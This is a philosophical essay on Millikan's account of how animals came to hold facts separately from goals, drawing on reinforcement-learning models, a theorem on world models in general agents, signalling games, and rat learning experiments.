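Millikan's account of goals starts from a disadvantage of fused states. Trakakis reports that an animal with only these states doesn't represent its goals in a format that lets it know whether or when it has reached them. The lecture notes mention the *Sphex* wasp, which in the usual story drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow and inspects the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a little during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, and may do this dozens of times. A wasp that could represent its goal and compare it with how things were might notice that the burrow was already fit for the cricket. Millikan proposes that animals came to have a common system of representation that could express projected goals and both present and future states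 of the world.

The book therefore orders the steps differently from the essay. In the essay, the common code comes last, belongs to human beings and is used for inference among facts. In the book, a common system appears much earlier, includes goals as well as facts, and lets an animal check its progress, although *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* adds that most animals don't represent what it would be to have completed a task. According to these notes, representing the goal is even the first step in separating descriptions from directions, whereas in the essay facts come before any goal with structure. The notes may overstate this, since the book's chapter on objects precedes the one on goals.

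The change may make it easier to see how inference began. To check whether it has reached its goal, an animal has to recognise that its representations of the present and of the goal have the same content. Recognising a middle term takes a similar ability, since the animal has to notice that two states overlap. But checking is simpler than inferring, because the animal only has to stop when the two match, without working out anything new. If representations of goals and facts first came to share a format for checking, animals could have had part of what inference requires before they made any practical inferences with separate facts and goals.

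## When separate states are worth their cost

Millikan's series of creatures shows how animals could have come to represent facts separately from goals, but not how much flexibility they would gain or what resources this would take. We can count both in a small invented example.

### Twenty sites and thirty paths

Suppose an animal lives among 20 sites, including a pond, an oak and a cave, connected by 30 two-way paths. Each site has three exits, which makes 60 in total. The animal has one or more needs, such as food and water, and can meet each need at only one site.

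The animal could get what it needs by storing one response for each site and each need. Hunger at the pond makes it take the left exit, which happens to bring it to the oak. Hunger at the oak makes it take the right exit, and so on until it reaches the cave, where it eats. This is one of Millikan's chains of affordances, activated by hunger. Each stored response is a fused state, because it directs the animal to take a particular exit and helps only if the food lies that way. But the animal can't use its hunger responses to find water, or to work out that the pond's left exit leads to the oak.

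Alternatively, the animal could store the 30 paths and, for each need, the site that meets it. The record of the path between the pond and the oak is purely descriptive, since it doesn't favour going in either direction, or going at all. To get food when it is at the pond, the animal has to join paths end to end from the pond to the cave, where the food is. The sites in between are the middle terms of this inference, and the conclusion is to take the left exit.

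The two systems have to store these numbers of records:

| Needs | One response per site and need | Paths, plus one record per need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 31 |
| 2 | 40 | 32 |
| 4 | 80 | 34 |

Each extra need adds 20 records to the fused system but only one to the separate system, because the same paths serve every need. So the separate system stores more records if the animal has one need, and fewer if it has two or more. The threshold is this low only because there are few paths. If a path joined every pair of sites, there would be 190 paths, and the two systems would store the same number of records at ten needs.

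Counting records also favours the separate system unfairly, because a path record has to pick out two of 20 sites, while a response only has to pick out one of three exits or staying put to eat. A site takes five binary digits and a response takes two. The separate system therefore takes 300 digits for its 30 paths and five more for each need, while the fused system takes 40 digits per need. By this measure, the separate system saves space only if the animal has at least nine needs, so saving space is a weak reason for an animal with few needs to store facts separately.

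A better reason is that the animal's surroundings and needs change. If the food moves from the cave to a hill, the animal with separate records replaces one of them and can then set off correctly from any site. The animal with stored responses may have to replace all 20 of its responses to hunger, although some will still be right if the hill lies in the same direction as the cave. It can correct them only by being hungry at those sites and finding out which exits now work. If a new need arises, such as for a plant to eat when ill, the first animal has to add only one record, while the second has to add 20 responses. If a landslide closes a path, the first animal again changes one record, but every response that led the second along that path is now wrong, whichever need it served.

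What the animal learns about paths while looking for water also helps it look for food, but responses it learned when thirsty don't.

### The cost of searching

The drawback of the separate system is that the animal has to find a route each time it acts. With three exits at every site, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to take four paths in a row, and the animal might have to consider all of them to find one that ends at the cave. If it never considered turning straight back, there would be 24. If it also kept track of the sites it had already considered, it would never have to consider more than 20 sites, however long the route, but it would have to remember that list while it searched. A bee with a map avoids most of this search because it can fly straight to its goal.

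The animal also needs the machinery for searching. Without it, the 31 records would be less useful than the 20 responses, because they wouldn't lead the animal to do anything. Millikan's premise that a purely descriptive state is useless until it combines with a goal means here that the animal needs a fixed amount of machinery before its first stored path does it any good.

An animal with few goals gains little from separate states. The frog, which only has to snap at flies, has no other use for a record of where they pass. Separate states also add little when conditions are stable. If the food stays in the cave for an animal's whole life, the animal has to learn its responses only once. If conditions are stable for many generations, natural selection can supply the response, as it has presumably done for chicks that run to the hen's call.

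Fused states are also better when the animal must act quickly. If it took the animal a twentieth of a second to consider each series of paths, considering 81 of them would take about four seconds, which is too long when a hawk is diving.

Errors also matter because they add up along a chain. Suppose each path the animal remembers is still open nine times in ten. A plan that relies on four of them will work about two times in three, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. A chain of four stored responses can also fail at any link. But an animal that has often walked from the pond to the cave has tested those responses together, while a planned route may combine paths it has never taken in succession. The difference is smaller if the animal can replan wherever it finds a path closed, since it then only has to take a detour.

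An animal could also use both systems, searching for a route once and then storing the result as a set of responses. It would not have to search again, but its responses would be wrong when the food moved. Millikan expects fused states to have survived wherever they do as well as separate ones. If she is right, the example suggests looking for them in behaviour that is urgent, serves one goal and depends on conditions that rarely change.

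### Value tables and models

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems can learn from rewards what to do, contains the same contrast. Some systems store a table of *action values*. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that the food in the cave is worth 10, that it loses a tenth of its value for each path after the first, and that a trip ends when the animal eats. If the cave is four paths from the pond by the left exit, the value of going left is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. If it is six paths away by the right exit, the value of going right is about 5.9, so the animal compares the two values and goes left.

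It can learn these values without learning where any path leads. After each move, it adjusts the value of that move towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best move from where it now is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount (0.9 in the example) and α controls how far the value moves each time. The maximum is over the actions a′ the animal could take next. Corrections therefore spread backwards along a route. If the second path from the pond closes, the animal first corrects the value at the oak, where it meets the obstruction. It corrects the value at the pond only when it next goes left from there.

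Other systems store a *transition model*, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s′) for arriving in each state. They then calculate the values by solving an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The equation sums over every state that the action might lead to. For each state, the system adds the reward there to the discounted value of the best next action, then multiplies the total by that state's probability. Because values appear on both sides of the equation, the system can start with every value at zero and apply the equation repeatedly. After one pass through the 60 exits, it has the right values next to the cave, and after four passes, or 240 small calculations, it has the right value for going left at the pond. Like search, this takes computation, and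 the system has to repeat it whenever the model or the rewards change.

An action value combines how good the food is with how far away it is, and the system can't recover either from the number. Food worth 7.29 at the next site would give the same value as food worth 10 at the end of four paths. In this respect, an action value resembles a fused state. A transition model is purely descriptive, since it would be the same whatever the system wanted.

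The reward function matches Millikan's notion of a goal less neatly. A reward of 10 for arriving at the cave depends on there being food in the cave as well as on how much the animal wants food. If the food ran out, the reward would have to change even if the animal were just as hungry. So a system can store its model and rewards separately and still mix some of its facts with its goals. To separate them in Millikan's sense, it would also need to store where the food is separately from what food is worth.

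### The revaluation test

These differences suggest a way to find out which kind of system an animal or machine has. In a *revaluation test*, an experimenter changes one fact, or the value of one outcome, and checks whether behaviour adjusts without new practice. Psychologists have used such tests on rats.

Suppose the experimenter carries the animal to the cave, bypassing the paths, and lets it eat food there that makes it ill. Later, the experimenter puts it at the pond when it is hungry. An animal that relies on action values will still go left, because it hasn't set out from the pond since it fell ill, so its value for going left is still 7.29. An animal that plans will use the new worth of the food and stay away from the cave. Only the first choices distinguish the two kinds of animal, because later choices may reflect learning from the new results of going left.

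The experimenter also has to choose the change carefully. Feeding the animal until it is full would make the food worth less to it, but an animal with stored responses would pass that test too, because its responses depend on hunger and it would do nothing once full. A better test would keep the animal hungry but put it off one food. If there are nuts in the cave and berries on the hill, and only the nuts have made it ill, an animal that can combine facts with its present wants should go to the hill.

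Passing even this test doesn't show that the animal has a map. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate arrangement, the *successor representation*. It consists of numbers M(s, a, s′), which give how often the system can expect to be in state s′ after taking action a in state s, if it then acts as it usually does. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do. The system multiplies these numbers by the rewards to get its action values:

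Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

If the animal's habits take it from the pond to the cave in four steps, M for going left and arriving at the cave is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Multiplying this by the food's worth, 10, gives 7.29 again. When the food's worth drops to 2, the value drops to 1.46 at once, without new practice or search.

But M records where the animal's habits lead, not where the paths lead. If a path closes, M is wrong for every site from which the animal used to go that way, and the animal has to learn the new numbers by moving around. If water appears on a hill that its habits never take it to, M for the hill is zero, so the water adds nothing to the value of any exit, even if a path runs there. The facts that M records are separate from the animal's present goals, but they still depend on its past goals, because the animal formed its habits while pursuing them.

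The three systems respond to changes as follows, supposing that the animal has found out about the change but hasn't practised since:

| Change | Stored responses or action values | Successor representation | Paths and needs stored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food loses its worth | Needs practice | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |
| The food moves | Needs practice | Adjusts at once if the animal's habits take it to the new site | Adjusts at once |
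| A path closes | Needs practice | Needs practice | Adjusts at once |

With 60 exits and 20 sites, the successor representation stores 1,200 numbers, far more than either of the other systems. It reduces the calculation needed when the animal acts and has some of the flexibility of a model. So there may be no simple answer to whether an animal has separated its facts from its goals, and an experiment that changes only a food's value won't distinguish this system from a map.

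### What a capable agent must know

The animal with 20 stored responses does perfectly well until something changes, so success at one task doesn't show that an animal holds separate facts. But perhaps an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must know how its world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem to this effect. By a world model they mean an approximation of the transition probabilities, such as the probability that going left from the pond leads to the oak. They assume that:

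- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can observe which state the environment is in and has at least two actions to choose from.
- The agent always does the same thing when it has the same history and the same goal.
- Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the oak and then the cave, or choices between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
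- For every goal up to some depth n, which must be more than 1, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

They prove that someone who knows only how such an agent would act, given each goal, can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

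Suppose that an action succeeds half the time, so that P is 0.5. If an agent does at least nine-tenths as well as the best possible agent on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.075. If it does only a tenth as well, but on goals up to depth 1,001, the error is at most about 0.071. An agent that is bad at very long tasks may therefore reveal as much as one that is good at shorter ones. But if the event is rare, with P at 0.01, the first agent's error could be as much as 0.015. This is larger than P, so that agent might know nothing about the event. If every exit always leads to the same site, as in the animal's world, P is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero.

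In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent choices. Suppose that a log crosses a stream near the pond and that the animal gets across seven times in ten. The experimenter gives it the goal of *either* turning left first and then getting across at most k times in ten attempts, *or* turning right first and then getting across more than k times. Its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If k is 6, a perfect agent turns right, because the chance of more than six successes is 0.65. If k is 7, it turns left, because the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62. The experimenter raises k until the agent switches, subtracts a half, and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65 for the chance of getting across. More attempts would give a better estimate, but ten already require a goal of depth 21, and no animal has the goal of failing to cross a log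 a certain number of times.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve with its very next action, an observer can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from its behavior, even if it always acts as well as possible. If the agent turns left to reach the oak, the observer can infer that turning left is at least as good a way to get there as turning right. But the agent could act the same way whether every action had the same small chance of success or the same large one. Millikan's frog, whose only goal is to catch the fly that is passing now, is roughly in this position. The result does not apply to the hungry animal at the pond, which needs several steps to reach the cave. But that animal has only one sub-goal, and the error bound from the earlier result is useless at that depth.

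The experiment tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents had between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, and the goals ranged in depth from 10 to 600. For agents with the least experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. For those with the most, it was 0.066 and 0.031, so longer goals helped much more when agents had more experience. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. However, these agents planned with a learned model. The method had no access to that model, but the experiment doesn't show that agents built another way would have one.

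In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) drops the assumption that the agent always acts in the same way. If δ is less than 1/2, the error still shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting partly at random. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

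### A recoverable model and a separate state

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a capable agent's policy (what it would do in each situation, given each goal) encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent has a descriptive state inside it, although the paper's title suggests that it has one.

Their own proof helps show how large the gap is. After its first turn, the best possible agent in the log example goes back to the log and tries again, whatever has happened so far. An animal could therefore do as well as possible at all these goals with a list of first turns, one for each value of k, and 20 stored responses that lead it to the log. None of these states describes how reliable the log is, which the experimenter works out by comparing the animal's choices.

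Nothing inside the animal uses an estimate of the log's reliability, so on Millikan's theory the animal doesn't represent it. Bauer's test gives the same result, because the experimenter, not the animal, detaches the fact from the responses. The animal would also fail a revaluation test. Suppose the log became slippery and the animal fell off a few times. An animal with a separate record of the log's reliability could change that record and then choose correctly for every k, but this animal would have to relearn its first turns.

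One could reply that an agent with such a list is unrealistic because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no agent could store a response for each. An agent that does well at all of them has to work out its responses from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect a very general agent to have some kind of internal model, but it rests on the limits of memory rather than on the theorem, which needs only a few of the goals. It also doesn't follow that the compact state would have a separate part for each fact.

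*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one. We would have better evidence of a separate state if we changed a state inside an agent and the agent then acted as if the world had changed. Researchers have done this with neural networks. Richens and colleagues warn that the tool used to find such a state often learns from labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the tool, or in both together.

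They also suggest that their theorem could help explain how advanced cognition evolved. Other theories cite uncertain food or complex social life. Richens and colleagues think simple navigation might be enough if animals had to succeed at new tasks the first time, perhaps because failure would kill them. This seems to mistake a precondition for a cause, as a careless reading of Millikan's argument does. Even if flexible animals need to know how their world works, we still have to explain why flexibility benefited them, and uncertain food may be part of the answer.

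### The split as a division of labour

The case for separate states has so far depended on what a single animal can do with them. Huttegger's (2007) rival explanation, in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, is that descriptions and directions differ in how a sender and a receiver divide the work of deciding what to do.

The explanation uses *signalling games*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the simplest one, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each act suits one state, and both players gain if the receiver chooses the act that suits the actual state. If they settle into using different signals for different states, each signal goes with both a state and an act. According to *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic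 meaning* (2012), the signals that evolve in such games seem to be hybrids between assertions and directives. This fits Millikan's view that the simplest signals are fused, but it is hardly independent evidence, since the game pairs each state with a single act.

Huttegger uses Lewis's distinction between indicative signals, which leave the receiver to deliberate, and imperative signals, which require the sender to deliberate instead. "Deliberation" here means any processing of information that leads to an output, so even a single cell might deliberate. Vervet monkeys run up trees at once when they hear the alarm call for leopards, but when they hear the call for snakes they stand on two legs and look around. Huttegger therefore suggests that we might interpret the leopard call as an imperative and the snake call as an indicative.

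The calls of California ground squirrels also support this interpretation. The squirrels seem to have one call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. These would be mistakes if the calls stood for kinds of predator. Huttegger suggests that the "air" call is instead an instruction to hide immediately, while the "ground" call is a report of something the others have time to watch.

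Huttegger then builds this into a game. In one state of the world, the players gain only if the sender deliberates, the receiver acts without deliberating and the act is right. In the other state, the receiver has to deliberate and the sender must not. Each player has 16 possible strategies. Huttegger simulated a population in which strategies spread if they do better than average, and every run ended in one of the two best arrangements, each about half the time. In both, the players use one signal as an imperative and the other as an indicative.

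In a second version, the players get half the usual gain when the wrong player deliberates but the act is still right. Each of the two best arrangements then appeared in about 40 per cent of runs. The other 20 per cent or so ended with one player always deliberating and the other never doing so, which makes the signals either all imperatives or all indicatives. These arrangements bring three-quarters of the maximum gain. If the half gain is raised to a full one, it no longer matters who deliberates, and the distinction between the two kinds of signal serves no purpose.

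We can apply this to a single animal by treating the mechanism that makes a representation as the sender and the one that uses it as the receiver. When the animal at the pond has a stored response to hunger, earlier learning has already settled which way to go. When it has only a record of the paths, the receiver still has to work that out. So the animal has to search if the choice is left until late, and has to relearn if the choice was made early and circumstances then change.

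But Huttegger's game leaves out the feature of beliefs that matters most to Millikan, which is that the same belief can serve different goals. Even when the receiver deliberates, each state has only one right act, so an indicative in the game always has the same use. Anna can use her memory of the key in different ways because her goals vary, but the players' goals are fixed. The game explains why some signals should leave the receiver more to work out, but not why an animal should store facts that could serve any of several goals. To explain that, we need something like the 20 sites, where an animal can use the same path to satisfy hunger today and thirst tomorrow.

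In *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, Chen (2025) observes that earlier signalling models of the distinction have focused either on the players' cognitive processes, as Huttegger's does, or on the information messages carry. Kevin Zollman (2011) also used signalling games to separate assertions from directives. The focus on information seems to suit Anna's case better, since her memory carries information about the key and hardly any about what she will do.

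## Whether other animals hold facts apart from goals

An animal that stores facts separately from its goals can use one fact for many purposes. Whether any animal other than humans does so is an empirical question, and Millikan has changed her answer over the years.

### Millikan's verdicts

In *Some Different Ways to Think*, Millikan says a bee makes a practical inference when it combines its map with what it sees. But she thinks nonhuman animals store only what stays the same from one encounter to the next, such as the sourness of lemons or the layout of the land. Humans may be the only animals with any use for a map of the past.

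In *What's inside a thinking animal?* Millikan draws the line between humans and other animals in a different place. Animals, like us, represent goals and know which intermediate goal leads to which, and they fill in the details from the affordances they perceive along the way. People usually need little more than this to hoe a garden or get dinner. She thinks the main difference lies in our concepts, because animals have only concepts that they or their species have tested by practical success.

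In her 2025 post on the Brains blog, Millikan goes further, suggesting that mice neither perceive nor learn that anything is the case, and know only how to do things. She imagines a chimpanzee that lives in a house and fetches itself a snack. The walls and floor guide it to the kitchen, and the look of the refrigerator guides it in opening the door, without the chimpanzee judging that the refrigerator is in the kitchen. We do the same when we let the look of a staircase guide our feet. An animal that could learn from experience might flourish on this kind of perception alone.

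The claim about concepts doesn't imply the claim about mice. A dog that has learned to recognise the pond and the barn by dealing with them could still store the fact that the pond is north of the barn, and use it when it is thirsty, wants to swim or is looking for ducks. Having only concepts tested in practice would limit which facts animals can hold, but not whether they can hold them apart from goals. The suggestion about mice does rule out holding facts apart from goals, and it is hard to see how mice could know less about their surroundings than bees. Millikan offers this suggestion tentatively, as a "clean and simple" and temptingly dramatic hypothesis.

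### Terrace's signing apes

Her main evidence for the hypothesis is the work of the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who spent three intensive years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He claimed success at first, but changed his mind after reviewing his own films and those of other researchers. In a 2019 book that Millikan quotes, he concludes that chimpanzees sign only to get rewards, and that they fail to learn language because they can't learn to use words to state things, rather than because the grammar is too hard. He also finds no evidence that any animal makes an utterance just to pass on information. Millikan had earlier cited a similar summary by Merlin Donald, who wrote in 1991 that apes sign only when the reward and whatever prompts the sign are present or nearly present.

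Terrace explains the difference by claiming that humans, unlike apes, are cooperative and naturally share information. Millikan suspects that apes don't state facts because they don't think them. But the films are evidence only of what apes do with signs. A chimpanzee that knew there were grapes in the cupboard, but had no interest in telling anyone, would sign only when it wanted grapes, just as Terrace found. On Millikan's own 1995 argument, a belief is useful because it combines with a goal, and an animal can combine the two without telling anybody. Terrace's explanation therefore seems at least as good as hers, and it leaves open what the apes know.

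Millikan also points out that the human cortex is much larger than the chimpanzee's and has many more folds, and she infers that evolution added something specific to it. This is weak evidence, since a larger cortex might just do more of what the smaller one did.

### Checking a concept without acting on it

She has a better reason for thinking human facts special, which concerns how we test our concepts. She calls the relevant kind of concept a *unicept*, an ability to recognise one thing through the many different ways it affects the senses. Her example in *What's inside a thinking animal?* is a dog, Rover, who recognises Bret, a member of his household, from the front and the back, near and far, by voice and by smell. He can make occasional mistakes, just as someone who can walk occasionally trips. But a unicept can also be faulty throughout. If Rover took Bret and Bret's twin for the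 same person, he would mix up what he learned about each. There must be some way for an animal, or for natural selection, to detect such faults.

One way an animal can test a concept is to act on it and see whether this works. A cat may run up a tree or turn and scratch, while a rabbit may dive into the brush. If Rover has learned to handle cats one way and rabbits another, with good results, then he is telling them apart. He is also helped by an ability, which may be innate, to keep track of a moving thing, since this shows him how the same thing looks at different distances and in different light. Millikan calls concepts tested by their results in action *practical* unicepts. An animal can have them only for things that it, or its ancestors, had to take account of while doing something.

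Humans also have concepts of things that are too small, too large or too distant to deal with, such as the stars, and of events that are long over, such as what Napoleon did after Elba. Millikan proposes that we test these concepts by checking whether the judgements we make with them agree. Someone can judge that a table is square by looking at it from two sides of the room, by feeling its corners and by measuring its diagonals. If the results agree, she is probably right about which table it is and about what makes something square. If four thermometers that work in different ways give the same melting point for what a chemist takes to be the same substance, they are probably all measuring one quantity in one substance. Concepts tested by agreement are *theoretical* unicepts.

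This test requires the thinker to notice when judgements disagree, and simple representations don't allow for this. If two bees dance for nectar in two different places, there may well be nectar in both, and a bee that doesn't dance isn't denying that there is nectar anywhere. Millikan gives the example of a man who put balm on a wound yesterday and infers that it will have closed by today. He looks, and it is open. Failing to see that the wound is closed isn't enough for him to learn from this. He has to see it as open and also treat "open" and "closed" as excluding each other. On Millikan's view, this means responding to the clash by correcting whatever misled him, perhaps his rule about how fast balm works. Using the word "not" goes a step further, because "The wound is not closed" means that the wound is in some state that excludes being closed, without specifying which. Millikan concludes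 that contradictions show up openly only among thoughts that have a subject and a predicate and that the thinker can negate.

Stored facts need a check of this kind more than responses do. An animal tends to give up a response that doesn't work, because it wastes time and energy. But a false belief about Napoleon does most people no harm, so if we generalised freely about such things and nothing corrected us, our errors would accumulate.

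Shea explains in *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts* that Millikan's 1984 book gave three reasons for testing concepts in thought. Acting on a bad concept could be fatal. We also have too many concepts, and acquire them too fast, to test them all in action. And an action depends on many representations, so when it fails we can't easily tell which was wrong. A contradiction narrows down the possible errors. In Shea's example, someone recognises her friend Hemara partly by her height, then judges that a woman she takes to be Hemara is short. She may be wrong about who the woman is, about the woman's height, or in assuming that nobody is both tall and short. Shea adds that there are often more possible errors than Millikan suggests, because many judgements rest on inference. For example, a chemist with a good concept of ethanol may mistake methanol for it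 because a thermometer reads too high.

Holding facts apart from goals therefore has a second benefit besides practical inference. When Anna works out that she should go to the kitchen, she combines a fact with a goal to produce an action. When she notices that two of her judgements conflict, she combines one fact with another and gets better at recognising things. Goals can't expose mistakes in this way, because Anna can want coffee while knowing that there is none, without either state being mistaken. Fused states aren't well suited to it either. If one hen calls from the gate and another from the barn, a chick can't run to both, but both calls may be correct. To notice that two fused states describe incompatible facts, the chick would have to compare what they describe and disregard what they direct it to do. This comes close to separating the description from the direction, which by Bauer's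 test an animal can't do with a fused state.

An animal could gain from this, as the monkey did from its knowledge of claw marks, without combining facts with a goal. If a bird recognises hawks by their outline and by their call, notices that the two sometimes disagree, and stops relying on the call, it will flee from hawks more reliably, even if a single state both represents the hawk and directs the bird to flee.

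### Whether people, or dogs, check their concepts this way

Shea finds good evidence that people monitor their judgements for consistency. He cites experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which people answered the same question on several occasions. They were more confident of the answers they gave consistently, and their confidence tracked consistency better than accuracy. People also tolerate a surprising amount of inconsistency between judgements they make in different contexts. Shea thinks this fits Millikan's hypothesis that we compare the judgements we are making at the time and don't search everything we believe.

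Millikan also claims that a contradiction makes us less inclined to use the concepts involved, or to apply them in the same way. Shea considers this plausible but knows of no experiment that has tested it directly. He suggests finding out which cues people rely on to make a judgement, showing them evidence for a contradictory judgement, and then testing whether they rely on those cues less.

Shea also doubts that the check requires negation. A thinker may only need to treat two properties as incompatible, even tacitly, so that it is surprised to judge that something has one after judging that it has the other. He points out that psychological processes generally produce expectations, and error signals when those expectations fail. If so, the ability to check concepts in this way may be much older than language.

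Shea's proposed experiment could be adapted for a dog. Suppose that Rover hears footsteps he takes to be the postman's, but the neighbour comes round the corner, and Rover has nothing to gain or lose from either of them. If he then relied less on footsteps to recognise the postman, he would have corrected a concept without any practical test of it, since nothing he was trying to do had failed. That result would count strongly against Millikan's claim that animals have only practical unicepts. The experiment would also be a better test of the claim than asking whether apes make statements.

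### Springle's objections

Springle's commentary on the blog post asks what about human language makes our thought special, since many other animals communicate. Springle finds three possible answers in Millikan's work. One is that human representations have contraries and simple signals don't. Springle objects that this only repeats that our thoughts have a certain logical form, without explaining how using a language would produce thoughts of that form. Another answer is that only humans are interested in "dead facts". Springle points to the use of such facts in inquiry, and also replies that other animals learn about things they may need only later, as when they explore a new place.

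She prefers the remaining answer, that language with its declarative form developed together with certain social practices. People ask one another for explanations and justifications, teach their children to speak correctly, and hold one another responsible for what they say. In the blog post, Millikan wonders whether human thought became declarative before language did. Springle suggests reading this to mean that declaratives began in early, partly linguistic forms of these practices.

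In her reply, Millikan calls language enormously helpful for declarative thought but doesn't insist that it was necessary. She also rejects part of the view behind Springle's preferred answer. Sellars, and later Robert Brandom, held that a concept gets its content from its place in a network of inferences, which a shared language determines. Millikan says that inferential connections among unicepts would differ from person to person, and that a person's language wouldn't determine them.

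This agrees with her earlier reply to Donald Davidson, who held that we can confirm we have recognised the same thing again only by agreeing with other speakers. In *What's inside a thinking animal?* she answers that someone who reaches the same judgement by sight, by touch and from several angles has similar evidence. If she is right, a creature living alone could check its concepts, so the social practices Springle describes would help but wouldn't be necessary.

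Millikan doesn't respond to the objection about exploring, the one that matters most for other animals. Her own earlier essay supports it, since she calls the exploring of an animal that makes maps "theoretical activity" there. If an animal can learn its way around a place before it wants anything there, it has learned something that doesn't depend on its present goals.

### Rats that learn a maze without food

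In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment that seems to show that rats can hold facts apart from goals. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Rats that found food at the end every day made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days, but did from the eleventh day on. Within a day or so, these rats were making about as few errors as those that had always found food. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had been learning the maze for ten days without showing it.

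Millikan says that experimenters who study animal learning "invariably" reward the animal for behaving as they want. Tolman and Honzik used a reward too, but only to bring out what the rats had already learned. Being taken out of the maze at the end might also have rewarded the rats on the early runs, but the rats that never found food were taken out too, and they went on making errors.

The simplest fused system could hardly have done this. If the rats had used action values, corrected one step at a time by the rule described earlier, the first meal would have raised only the value of the last correct turn. The next day's run would have raised the value of the turn before it, and the effect of the food would have taken 14 runs to reach the first choice point. A rule that credited every turn in a successful run would be faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns the rat made on the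 way.

It doesn't follow that the rats had purely descriptive states. Millikan asks whether an animal that comes across water when it isn't thirsty can learn from this how to find water when it is. She allows that some animals may remember affordances that they had no use for at the time. But she argues that if affordances are all an animal ever perceives, remembering them will never give it facts. On this view, a rat in the maze learned how to get from each junction to the next, and began to use this know-how when there was food at the end. The successor representation would also be enough to explain their behavior, since the rats had already wandered to the place where the food would be.

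This reading stretches the notion of an affordance. The rat pup's perception of a nipple counts as an affordance because the pup would suck if it were hungry, so the perception has a particular use. Tolman and Honzik's rats were hungry, but for ten days the seventh junction had nothing to do with eating. What they learned about it could help them reach whatever might turn up later, which is close to Millikan's own description of facts that animals collect for indeterminate uses.

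We could test whether a rat has learned that a path joins two junctions, or only how to get from the first to the second, by making it start from the other end. The fact that a path joins them is equally useful in both directions, but knowing how to go one way doesn't help the rat get back. The rats in the 1930 experiment had to go only one way. Their success is good evidence that they had learned something apart from any present goal, but it doesn't show that they had learned facts about the paths that were equally useful in both directions.

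### Rats that go off their food

Latent learning experiments test whether an animal's knowledge of its surroundings depends on what it wants. Psychologists have also studied whether an animal's desire for something depends on how it learned to get it. They test this with *outcome devaluation*, a version of the revaluation test in which they make a food unpleasant and then check whether the animal still works for it.

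Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. One kind was sugar and the other was a mixed diet. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride to make them ill, some after they had eaten the pellets they worked for and others after they had eaten the free ones. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without giving them any food. The rats that had gone off the pellets they used to work for pressed less than the others. Illness in general can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. Nor could the rats have learned during the test that pressing brought them unpleasant food, because they got no food.

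To behave this way, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately. For example, pressing the lever produces sugar pellets, and sugar pellets are now unpleasant, so the pellets are the middle term that connects the two.

Perhaps a richer kind of fused state would be enough. The rat might store a response with a label, such as "press this for sugar", and going off sugar might then block every response with that label. This stored state would be fused, because it directs pressing and is useful only if pressing produces sugar. But it would have to share content with the rat's new aversion, and the rat would have to be able to match the two for foods it hasn't disliked before. By the rough test that distinguishes inference from a switch, this is an inference, and one of its premises is a fused state that the rat uses whole, like the nectar mark on the bee's map.

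Passing the test therefore requires some practical inference, but not a separate record of the fact that the lever produces sugar. Mice that know only how to do things could pass, as long as they also know what they get by doing them. The rat must have learned the worth of the food separately, since it learned this away from the lever and then applied it there. It also has to represent the food in enough detail to distinguish sugar from other pellets, which a bare drive like hunger doesn't do. So the experiment is better evidence that rats have separate goals than that they have separate facts. We would have better evidence that the rat holds the fact separately if it used the fact for something other than deciding whether to press. For example, the rat might go to look for sugar when a machine moved the lever.

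Long training changes the result. In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed less after coming to dislike the food if they had previously made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. With more training, the sight of the lever seems to have come to trigger pressing directly. We would expect this of an animal that works out what to do when an action is new and later relies on a stored response.

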